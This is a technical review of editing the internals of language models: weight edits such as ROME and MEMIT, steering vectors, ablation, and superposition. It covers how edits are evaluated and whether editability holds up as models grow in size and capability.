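# Designing neural networks whose internals stay editable as they grow more capable

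## What it means to edit a model's internals

Model editing means changing what a trained neural network does by altering its internals directly, rather than by retraining it or rewording the text it is given. A neural network computes its outputs using numbers called weights or parameters, often billions of them, which training adjusts automatically until the outputs fit a set of examples. Because no engineer picks the individual values, there is no record of which weights hold which fact or habit. Researchers still look for ways to change one thing at a time, because retraining a large model to fix an outdated fact is expensive, and because the same tools might remove a dangerous skill or a bad tendency. A network's editability is how well a chosen change takes effect, stays confined to its target and lasts. Whether networks can stay editable as they grow more capable is an open problem.

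Suppose a language model completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle", and someone wants it to answer "Paris" instead. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses this example. It deliberately tests edits with false facts, because a model that gives a false answer after the edit almost certainly got it from the edit.

A weight edit changes a few of the model's stored numbers, so that the model gives the new answer from then on. Steering changes the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes for each input, and leaves the weights alone. It usually works by adding a fixed vector that pushes the activations toward "Paris". Ablation switches off the part of the network that supplies "Seattle", for instance by setting its output to zero.

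A weight edit is the natural choice for changing a single fact. A steering vector pushes the model toward "Paris" for as long as it is on, even when the question is about the Golden Gate Bridge, so steering is better suited to broad tendencies such as flattery or refusal. Ablation can remove "Seattle" but can't put "Paris" in its place, so it suits cases where removal is enough.

### The parts of a transformer

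Nearly all large language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019 often used in editing research, each vector has 1,600 entries. The vector passes through 48 layers, and each layer adds its output to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Layers communicate only through the stream, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

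Attention layers and feed-forward layers both add to the stream. Attention moves information between positions in the text, for example from "Space Needle" to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. A feed-forward layer (often called an "MLP") works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the size of the stream. The numbers between the two multiplications are the activations of the layer's neurons. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

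Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a reading of these layers on which much of the later editing work rests. Leaving out constants, they write the layer as

FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

where x is the incoming vector and f the nonlinear function. Each neuron owns one row of K, its key, and one row of V, its value. The key acts as a pattern detector, and the value is what the neuron adds to the output when the pattern is present. To test this they took a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, sampled 160 keys, pulled out the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly, and had graduate students look for regularities. The students found at least one for every key. One key responded to text about television shows, another to phrases ending in a range of times. Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's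 parameters, so if they work as a memory, it is a large one.

### Rewriting one fact in the weights

Meng and colleagues based a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) on this picture. To find where a fact is stored, they ran GPT-2 XL on a prompt, then ran it again with noise added to the subject's name so that the right answer became unlikely. They then restored one internal state at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. Over 1,000 facts, restoring a feed-forward layer had the most effect in the middle of the network at the subject's last token, where it recovered up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention.

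The edit then needs two vectors. The key k stands for the subject: it is the pattern of neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over some 50 short random lead-ins so that it does not depend on one context. (Here the key is the whole pattern across the layer, where Geva and colleagues had one key per neuron.) The new value v* is an output for the layer that makes the model produce "Paris". A numerical search finds it, with a penalty if the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" drifts, since the thing should remain a tower. With both in hand, ROME replaces the layer's second matrix W by

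W′ = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The layer currently outputs Wk for the Space Needle, so v* − Wk is the correction it needs. C describes which directions the layer's keys commonly occupy. Meng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia text by averaging the product of each key with itself. Multiplying k by the inverse C⁻¹ gives less weight to directions that many other keys share. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, and the denominator is a single number that sets the scale. The added term is therefore one column times one row, which is what "rank-one" means. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) makes this explicit in its derivation.

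Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*, because the scaling cancels. The edit also changes the output for any other key k₂, by the same correction times (kᵀC⁻¹k₂)/(kᵀC⁻¹k). Suppose for simplicity that C has no effect, both keys have length one and their overlap is 0.6. Then the output for k₂ moves by six-tenths of the Space Needle's correction. Among all matrices that send k to v*, W′ disturbs the stored pairs least in total squared error, but even when the total is small, the error on one key close to k can be large. Real networks hold many overlapping patterns, which is called superposition, so the overlap is rarely zero.

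The edit also works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that after editing "The Space Needle is in Seattle", changing the reverse statement, "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", requires a separate edit.

### Steering and ablation

The steering rule is shorter:

h′ = h + a·v

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and the coefficient a sets how strongly v is applied, with a negative value steering the opposite way. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed v from a single pair of prompts by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". With that vector added, GPT-2 XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of completions containing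 wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%.

The difference between two prompts includes incidental features of each, so the usual method now averages over many prompts. It subtracts the mean activation of texts that lack the target property from the mean activation of texts that show it. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes this difference-in-means vector as a widely used estimator; the experimenter computes one candidate per layer and token position and keeps one of them. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used matched pairs. Each pair repeats one multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end, so the subtraction removes most of what the two texts have in common. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026)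 points out that averaging the paired differences gives the same vector as subtracting the two means.

The effect of a steering vector varies by behavior. Panickssery and colleagues measured the probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the answer matching a behavior. For corrigibility (accepting changes by the developers), it was 0.57 unsteered, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. For sycophancy, the figures in the same order were 0.63, 0.60 and 0.56, so adding the vector did not increase it. Using a larger coefficient doesn't solve this, because it lowers the quality of the text.

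Ablation removes the contribution of a chosen part of the model, without the experimenter having to find a direction first. The experimenter replaces what that part adds to the residual stream with zero or with its average over many inputs. Using the average is gentler because later layers still receive a typical value. Turner and colleagues count the ablation of attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) as a form of activation engineering, but note that people mostly use it to interpret models. Ablation is useful for editing when the part holds the one thing an editor wants to remove and little else, which is unlikely in a network that wasn't trained to be separable.

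### What makes an edit good

Suppose two imaginary editors each carry out the Space Needle request, and someone then puts five prompts to each edited model.

| Prompt | Wanted | Editor A | Editor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Space Needle is located in the city of | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| To visit the Space Needle, fly to | Paris | Seattle | Paris |
| The country with the Space Needle is | France | United States | France |
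| Pike Place Market is in the city of | Seattle | Seattle | Paris |
| The Seattle Aquarium is in the city of | Seattle | Seattle | Paris |

The first row measures efficacy, how fully the edit produces the intended change, and both editors score 100%. The next two rows measure generalization, to a paraphrase and to an implied fact. Editor A scores 0% on these because it has taught the model only one sentence. The last two rows measure locality, how much unrelated behavior stays the same. Editor B scores 0% on these because its edit has side effects: the model now places everything in Seattle in France.

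Real editing methods can fail by changing unrelated facts or by not carrying the edit over to paraphrases. Meng and colleagues inserted false facts into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, by ordinary fine-tuning (further training) of a single layer. The edits succeeded on 100% of the edited prompts and 96.6% of paraphrases, but the model preferred the right answer for neighboring subjects only 10.3% of the time, down from 83.0% before the edit. When they limited how far each weight could move, the score on neighboring subjects rose to 78.6%, but the score on paraphrases fell to 47.9%. Their own method, ROME, scored 99.1% on paraphrases and 78.9% on neighboring subjects.

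Measured efficacy depends heavily on the scoring method. Meng and colleagues count an edit as a success if the new answer has become more probable than the old one, which is a lenient test. Other tests feed the model the correct answer piece by piece and check whether it would have produced each next piece. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, instead let edited models freely answer questions that they had got wrong before the edit. Six editing methods on Llama 2 7B averaged 38.5%, compared with about 96% under the customary scoring. The scoring method can also change how editors rank. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, compared four editors on GPT-J using one set of false facts. MEMIT, a successor to ROME that makes many edits at once, came first under Meng and colleagues' rule, but last and third under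 two others.

Implied facts are harder to test, because someone has to work out what each edit implies. If Lionel Messi changes teams, for example, his league and country of residence may change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test of such consequences with about 5,000 edits. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model must also identify Prince as that sibling's brother, give the same answer when asked about Prince Roger Nelson, and update its answers about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records. The edit must leave Prince's mother and existing sister unchanged. The editing methods tested mostly changed the fact itself and missed much of what followed from it. Researchers still use these criteria, for instance in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through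 Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026).

The Prince example also shows that locality has no meaning until someone decides which changes are consequences of an edit and which are side effects. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should presumably stop listing it among the sights of Washington State, but the one-sentence request does not specify this.

The usual locality scores are a poor measure of whether an edit changed the model's behavior on unrelated questions, because they compare the edited model's answers with a reference answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, found that even the unedited Llama 3 8B agreed with the reference on only about 33% of the locality questions in ZsRE, a standard test set. They instead define locality by the distance between the model's outputs before and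 after the edit on the same unrelated question. That seems clearly right, so older reports of high locality deserve some suspicion.

A few questions unrelated to the edit can also miss broad damage, so a careful evaluation separately tests general abilities such as reasoning and summarization. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) did this on eight tasks for models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In the worst case, a single edit with a method called Knowledge Neurons changed under 1% of the weights in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-1 but reduced its scores to nearly zero on every task. With ROME, another editing method, performance declined more gradually as edits accumulated.

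An edit is durable if it survives later changes to the model. Further edits can undo it: Yang and colleagues saw average success fall to about 10% after 1,000 edits in a row. Further training can too. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, made 1,000 edits to Llama 2 7B with a method called AlphaEdit, then fine-tuned the model on unrelated commonsense questions. Edit success dropped from 93% to 50%. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that facts GPT-2 XL had learned in its original training held steady through four kinds of fine-tuning, while edited facts generally fared worse, so passing every test on the day of the edit doesn't show that a fact is as firmly established as a learned one.

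### Size, data and capability

Whether editing gets harder as models improve is at least three questions, though papers often treat them as one under the word "scale". Editing could get harder with parameter count (the number of weights in the network), with training data (the amount and kind of text used to train them), or with capability (how well the finished model does on some test). None of these can stand in for another, since a newer model can beat an older one of the same size.

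Cheng and colleagues conclude that larger models keep their edits better under fine-tuning, but the models they compared come from different families. In their averages on ZsRE, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) lost about 41% of its editing success, GPT-J (6 billion) about 16%, and Llama 2 (7 billion) about 40%. The largest model lost about as much as the smallest. Some difference between the families matters, perhaps in training data or architecture, and this comparison does not separate its effect from that of size.

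A cleaner design compares models within one family, as *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) does with versions of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Even within a family, capability rises with size, so their effects are hard to tell apart. Separating them requires models of equal size with different amounts of training, or models of different sizes that perform equally well. The distinction matters in practice because size and capability could have opposite effects on editing. If edits affect unrelated behavior because a network has to represent many patterns in few dimensions, then a wider network might be easier to edit, while the same network with more knowledge stored in it might be harder.

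### Finding handles or building them

Every editing method so far requires a set of weights, a direction or a removable part that someone can act on to change one thing and little else. With ROME and difference-in-means steering, researchers look for one of these after ordinary training, which rewarded the network only for good predictions.

The keys that Geva and colleagues examined had recognizable patterns. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that these ordinary units are nearly as interpretable as a tool designed to separate activations. But each key had 3.6 patterns on average, and a typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction was not the top prediction of any single neuron in it. A fact spread over hundreds of neurons that each serve other functions is hard to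 isolate.

Developers can instead train a network to have parts that can be edited from the start, by limiting its connections, making each unit represent one concept, or routing chosen kinds of data to parts that can later be removed. They must decide before training what kinds of change someone may want later, and the network may perform worse as a result. Searching a trained network for parts to edit requires no changes to training and works on existing models, but it can only use whatever structure training happened to produce.

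## Why an edit to one thing disturbs others

Editing one fact in a trained network can disturb others because the network represents features (properties of the input, such as "this is about Seattle") as directions that overlap slightly. This overlap lets it store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. GPT-2 XL's residual stream has 1,600 dimensions, so it has at most 1,600 mutually perpendicular directions, and its training text mentions far more people, places and subjects than that. If each fact had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, rewriting one would leave the rest unchanged.

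### How features come to share dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in networks small enough to draw. Each network had to compress a list of feature values x into a shorter list h and then recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction, b is a set of adjustable offsets, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The experimenters varied how often each feature was absent. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were always present represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

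When five feature directions form a regular pentagon, turning on one feature at strength 1 gives a reading of 0.31 on each of the two neighboring directions and −0.81 on each of the two far ones. ReLU removes the negative readings and a negative offset cancels the 0.31 readings, so the network still recovers the feature. If two features are on at once, the errors add up and some get through. Two features are seldom on together when each is rare, as many are. Elhage and colleagues note that language models have learned about several of their paper's authors, who are presumably mentioned in far fewer than one in a million tokens.

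Training fits the offsets to the interference that ordinary inputs produce, so it doesn't prepare them for the disturbance an edit adds. As superposition formed in the toy networks, small input changes chosen to do harm became more than three times as damaging, and the damage closely tracked the number of features per dimension. This is only a hint of the danger from edits, and it is closer to a worst case than a typical one because an editor isn't trying to do harm.

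### How much of an edit reaches another fact

ROME's edit to the Space Needle also moves the output for any other key k₂, by a share p of the same correction:

p = (kᵀC⁻¹k₂) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Leaving C aside, p for keys of length one is the cosine of the angle between them.

C helps when the overlap comes from something that most keys share. Suppose two keys each have a component of 0.8 along a common direction and 0.6 along a direction of their own, so their cosine is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the average squared size of keys is 16 times larger along the common direction than along the others, C⁻¹ divides the common part by 16. The numerator of p becomes 0.04, the denominator becomes 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40, and p falls to 0.1. p is also proportional to the length of k₂, so it can exceed 1.

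Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, extended this calculation to repeated edits. After n edits, the output for a bystander fact has moved by

p₁δ₁ + p₂δ₂ + … + pₙδₙ

where δᵢ is the correction made by edit i and pᵢ is the share that reaches the bystander. Edited facts are bystanders to every later edit, so the first edit in a series is exposed to the most interference and the last to none. This is one reason to expect the collapse that Yang and colleagues saw after 1,000 edits in a row.

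For two unrelated facts, p can be estimated from the typical cosine between their keys. The squared cosines between a vector and any d perpendicular directions in d-dimensional space add up to 1, so the average square is 1/d and a typical cosine is 1/√d. That is about 0.036 for d = 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2, and 0.011 for d = 8,192, the width of Llama 2 70B. ROME's keys are patterns across feed-forward neurons, which usually number about four times the network's width, so both figures roughly halve. By this estimate, an unrelated fact receives at most a few percent of the correction, and widening the network makes the problem go away.

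But a wider network can represent more features that an edit can disturb. If N other features point in random directions in d dimensions, their squared spillovers add up to about N/d times the square of the correction. N/d is 100 for a network with 768 dimensions and 76,800 features, and also for one with 8,192 dimensions and 819,200 features. Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the width of their toy networks doubled the number of features learned, as long as many more remained to learn, so the total squared spillover need not fall as networks grow.

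Any single bystander is still disturbed less in the wider network. Suppose 1,000 unrelated edits make corrections of equal size whose effects point in random directions. Together they change one bystander by about √(1000/768) = 1.1 times the size of one correction in the narrow network, enough to overwrite it, and √(1000/8192) = 0.35 times in the wide one. All of this assumes random directions, but the directions in real networks aren't random.

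### Overlap in wider networks

Arranging features more cleverly can't reduce their overlap much below that of a random arrangement, because once features greatly outnumber the d dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least about 1/√d. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used this bound to help explain why larger models predict text better. They also measured overlap between the rows of the output matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token, in four model families ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/d.

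That is good evidence about overlap, but Liu and colleagues did not edit any models. A wider model also doesn't need a larger vocabulary, but it probably stores more facts, so total interference may fall for tokens and not for facts. They add that models seem to have grown from 70 billion to 700 billion parameters mostly by adding layers, which would leave overlap unchanged. Someone editing a network would want less superposition, but Liu and colleagues recommend encouraging it because, among their toy networks of equal width, those with more superposition had lower error.

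Hu and colleagues computed p for every pair among 128 subjects, such as people and products, in each layer of models from several families. Every layer of every model had some overlap. To compare sizes, they used eight models: three of GPT-2, three of Pythia (1 to 6.9 billion parameters) and two of Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion). Within each family, the values of p tended to cluster more tightly around zero in larger models. The values for Llama 2 were less tightly clustered than those for much smaller GPT-2 and Pythia models, so something besides size also matters.

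Hu and colleagues summarized the overlaps using kurtosis, which is high when most values sit near the center and a few lie far out. Kurtosis is an awkward choice because it describes the shape of a distribution, not its width, and a few very large overlaps also raise it. The researchers also did not test whether edits to the larger models did less damage.

The large overlaps are more worrying. At the first layer, the overlap p between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky was above 0.95 in all three GPT-2 models and 1.00 in GPT-J. An edit there that changed one man's native language to French would change the other's too. Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 also scored 1.00 in GPT-J. Editors rarely work in the first layer, but Hu and colleagues found other overlapping pairs in later layers.

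Extra width may not separate such pairs, because overlap between related features can be useful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words occur in a stretch of Wikipedia text. "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together, so when their directions overlap, the presence of one helps the network recover the other. With 200 dimensions, words clustered by meaning. With 800, the clusters weakened, but they returned when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is also used to train many language models. Weight decay favors the solution that exploits correlations because that solution needs smaller weights.

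Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, found such side effects in Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They shifted a word's input vector along one scale of meaning, such as ugly–beautiful, and asked the model to place the word on other scales. Making "winter" more beautiful also made it more kind. These side effects were proportional to the cosine between the two scales. In the 12-billion model, many of these cosines were between 0.1 and 0.3, whereas random directions in even 1,000 dimensions would give about 0.03. The side effects were largest in the smallest model, where they averaged 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned scales, but they were still substantial in the other two.

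When Kozlowski and colleagues tried an existing method of rescaling the space to remove these overlaps, the agreement between the model's word positions and human ratings dropped by about 20%. Some of the overlap is apparently part of what the model has learned about meaning, so an edit that avoided all of it would also miss some changes that should follow from it.

### Backup routes and self-repair

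An edit can also fail because the network has another way to reach the old answer. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that, in factual recall, switching off (ablating) one attention layer caused another to contribute more. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes, using text from the full training distribution. Later parts of the model made up for some of the loss, but the amount varied greatly from prompt to prompt and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

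Researchers identified two contributing mechanisms. The first is normalization, in which the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before reading it. If removing a head shrinks the stream by 10%, rescaling strengthens everything that remains by about 11%, including any other evidence for "Seattle". The second involves a small number of later neurons that normally cancel part of what the head wrote, and so have less to cancel when the head is gone.

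Suppose a head adds 3 points to the score for "Seattle" and later neurons normally take 1 point back. Ablating the head lowers the score by only 2. Ranking parts of a network by how much removing them lowers the score will underrate this head, a problem that *The Hydra Effect* raises for automated searches. It's unclear why networks compensate for ablation, since nobody ablates them in normal use.

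Backup routes make superposition more disruptive during an edit. An editor needs a larger correction to outweigh all the routes, and every bystander receives its share p of that correction.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues chose ROME's layer by causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's name and restores one internal state at a time. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the layer where tracing finds a fact is the best place to change it. They edited 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, at nine layers. At ROME's usual layer, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding each fact's tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

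ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably comes from the last layer's poor score. But the finding held across changes of model, dataset and success measure, and for other editing goals, including erasing a fact, where knowing the fact's location ought to help most. Across all goals and editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

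Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what the other layers contribute to the residual stream: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) offers a more specific mechanism, in which a rank-one edit works through a normally dormant pathway. Consider an activation with two numbers. The first is −1 for Seattle and +1 for Paris, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0, but a positive value would make later layers produce the answer "Paris". Changing the Seattle activation (−1, 0) only along the direction (1, 1), until it matches the Paris activation along that direction, gives (0, 1), and the model answers "Paris". Replacing the whole activation with the Paris one gives (1, 0), which doesn't change the answer. The edit therefore succeeds even though this activation had no part in producing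 the original answer.

Researchers still disagree about what such effects mean. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a reply that they can still be meaningful, but classes them as effects the network doesn't produce on its own. It also notes that such an intervention can leave activations at their normal size, so checking for unusually large values won't detect it.

Steering experiments support the same conclusion. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to get more truthful answers from the language model Alpaca-7B. They picked the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. With simple steering vectors, these heads did much better than random ones, but random heads were often just as good once the vectors were optimized for the task. Of 24 random heads steered one at a time, five did as well as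 fine-tuning across the whole model. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model keeps the behavior in the edited part.

Tracing the same fact can lead to different layers depending on how the prompt is worded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring edits, traced "Seattle" to layer 18 for "The Space Needle is located in downtown" and to layer 14 for "You can find the Space Needle in downtown".

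Tracing helps more in some cases. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 between the layers that tracing favors and those where edits work in one model, LLaDA, but only 0.33 in another, Dream, where edits worked across a broader range of layers. These figures compare layers, while Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing predicts success for individual facts, so the two results are compatible. For choosing a layer, however, *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports better edits with a method based on gradients (how the error responds to small weight changes) than with causal mediation, the family of methods that includes tracing.

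Nobody knows the true location of a fact in an ordinary model. As *LACUNA* (2026) points out, scoring one localization method against another therefore only measures whether they agree. *LACUNA* avoids this problem by fixing where the knowledge will be stored before the model is trained on the data. This approach is also attractive for editing, because a developer who decides the location during training doesn't have to find it afterward.

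### What three kinds of structure should change

Some direct evidence suggests that edits do less collateral damage in less entangled networks. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports experiments that removed knowledge from different models using the same data and the same three algorithms. With every algorithm, the more disentangled models lost less of what they were supposed to keep. Developers can try to reduce entanglement through sparsity, single-concept units or modules, and each approach should leave a different pattern of side effects.

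Weight sparsity, which sets most connections to zero, should make side effects few and easy to trace, but not necessarily small. Changing a weight can directly affect only a handful of later units, but if one of those units serves two purposes, the change affects both in full. Activation sparsity, which leaves most neurons inactive on any given input, affects p. Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons and each key uses a random 40 of them. Two unrelated keys then share 0.39 neurons on average, and about two-thirds of pairs share none. Leaving C aside, p is exactly zero for those pairs. An edit should therefore have no effect on most facts and a noticeable effect on a few.

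Single-concept units should limit the remaining side effects to related concepts. Changing the unit for Seattle should not affect Mayakovsky, however strong the edit, but it would affect Pike Place Market and the aquarium along with the Space Needle. Moving only the Space Needle would require changing the connection between two units. Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition from their toy networks by penalizing activations, but this increased the error, and they expect a network without superposition to need many more neurons for the same performance. They consider mixture-of-experts models, which run only a few of many parallel sub-networks on each token, one possible way to add those neurons without a matching increase in computation.

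Modules will probably keep an edit's side effects from spreading to other modules, but won't reduce them within the module being edited. Switching off a chemistry module should leave knowledge of history intact, but it may remove school chemistry along with the dangerous kind, because facts within the module can overlap as much as they do in any other network. Backup routes matter more here than overlap does. If the rest of the network has also learned some chemistry, removing the module can leave much of the skill in place, even if it disturbs nothing else.

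## Weight edits in ordinary models of different sizes

Ordinary models lack sparse weights, single-concept units and modules, so a weight editor has to work with whatever overlap training produced between facts. An edit to a wider network disturbs each fact it isn't meant to change less, but a wider network probably also stores more facts, so we can't tell from theory alone whether larger models are harder to edit. Experiments could show this, but most use models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and few compare sizes within one family.

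### From one fact to thousands

ROME changes one fact in one layer. Its successor MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer), which Meng and collaborators published later in 2022, inserts many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. In each layer it replaces the second feed-forward matrix W by

W′ = W + RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

Each column of K is the key of one new fact, and the matching column of R is the correction that fact needs. As in ROME, C describes the keys that ordinary text produces, but here a multiplier sets how much the old associations count against the new ones. The update is therefore a compromise between old and new associations. For a single fact, MEMIT applies only a fraction s/(1 + s) of the correction, where s = kᵀC⁻¹k, while ROME applies all of it.

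MEMIT works better than ROME when facts overlap. If ROME edits two overlapping facts in turn, the second edit also changes the first fact's output. MEMIT solves for both facts together, and KKᵀ includes their overlap, so both outputs can be correct.

To spread the change, the editor picks several consecutive layers and searches for the vector the residual stream should carry after the last one. With five layers, the first supplies a fifth of the correction, the second supplies a quarter of what remains, and so on until the last supplies the rest.

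Solving for facts together keeps them from overwriting each other only within one batch. C is computed from general text and doesn't include the facts inserted earlier, so a second batch can overwrite the first. Editing performance also generally fell when Pohl and colleagues raised the batch size to as many as 2,048 edits on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

### How a series of edits ends in collapse

Each edit spills a little onto overlapping facts, and the spills add up. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, describe another way for damage to build up. They record a layer's activations on many inputs and sort the directions in activation space by how much the activations vary along them. In layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the spread along the widest direction is about 75 million times the spread along the narrowest. A push that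 is negligible in a wide direction can be enormous in a narrow one. The measure they use is

r = |c| / (σ/√n)

where c is how far the edit pushes the activations along a direction, and σ/√n is the typical size of the activations along it over n inputs. If every edit pushes the same way, r grows in proportion to the number of edits, which Ren and colleagues treat as the worst case. With pushes of random sign it would grow only as the square root.

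This ratio is a poor guide to harm, though. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, a single edit raised r above 1 in 4,095 of 4,096 directions in most of the layers examined. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit gave nearly identical figures. Yet 100 ROME edits cut the model's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 53% to zero, while 100 AlphaEdit edits left it at 53%.

The collapse itself is easy to see. Ren and colleagues edited Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with facts from ZsRE, one after another, and let the model answer freely. These are the shares of edited facts it got right:

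| Edits in a row | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% | 83% |
| 20 | 43% | 73% | 83% |
| 50 | 2% | 75% | 83% |
| 500 | 2% | 71% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 74% |

With MEMIT, the model failed with little warning. It was almost as good after 500 edits as after 20, but by 1,000 it could no longer recall the edits and also scored zero on unrelated questions, so the whole model had failed.

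### Comparisons by size from 2023 and 2024

The best-designed early comparison used Pythia, a family of models that share the same training data. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, edited six of these models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and then gave them general tests. They concluded that ROME's damage grows more slowly in larger models, while MEMIT's damage doesn't depend on size. Their own scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, don't support this well:

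| Pythia model | Before editing | After 10 ROME edits | After 100 MEMIT edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 24.4% | 0% | 24.7% |
| 410M | 26.1% | 0% | 26.3% |
| 1B | 25.5% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 2.8B | 28.0% | 22.7% | 25.6% |
| 6.9B | 25.7% | 1.9% | 25.6% |
| 12B | 26.2% | 2.6% | 25.9% |

The 1-billion-parameter model did best after ten ROME edits, and the two largest collapsed. After 50 edits, every model scored at or near zero. Guessing on MMLU's four-option questions scores 25%, and none of these models did much better than that before editing. MMLU can therefore show when a model stops giving answers, but it can hardly show a loss of knowledge, so the flat MEMIT column is uninformative. The MEMIT scores for the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models are also identical to four decimal places on all four benchmarks, which looks like a copying error.

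Li and colleagues found much clearer differences between two models of the same size. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama 2 7B's MMLU score fell only from 45.9% to 44.3%, while Mistral 7B's fell from 62.3% to 24.6%. With PMET, a variant of MEMIT, Llama 2 still scored 45.7% after 1,000 edits, while Mistral scored zero after 20. Comparisons across model families have to account for differences this large.

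The result most favorable to large models comes from Cohen and colleagues, who made single ROME edits to six models with 345 million to 20 billion parameters and asked about facts that follow from each edit. Accuracy rose with size, but only the three smallest models, all versions of GPT-2, belong to one family. On edits to randomly chosen facts, GPT-J (6 billion) averaged 48.8%, LLaMA (7 billion) 48.7% and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) 58.3%, so the gain at the top of the range comes from one model with its own training data.

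The scoring also raises the success rates, because Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and only questions whose underlying facts the model already knew. They examined 200 ROME failures on each of three models, and the model still gave the old answer in only 20% to 27% of them. In the rest, it declined to answer or gave a new wrong answer. ROME on GPT-J got 53.8% of the logical consequences right for randomly chosen facts but only 5.5% for facts about popular subjects, perhaps because popular subjects have more facts connected to them. A more knowledgeable model may have this problem with more subjects.

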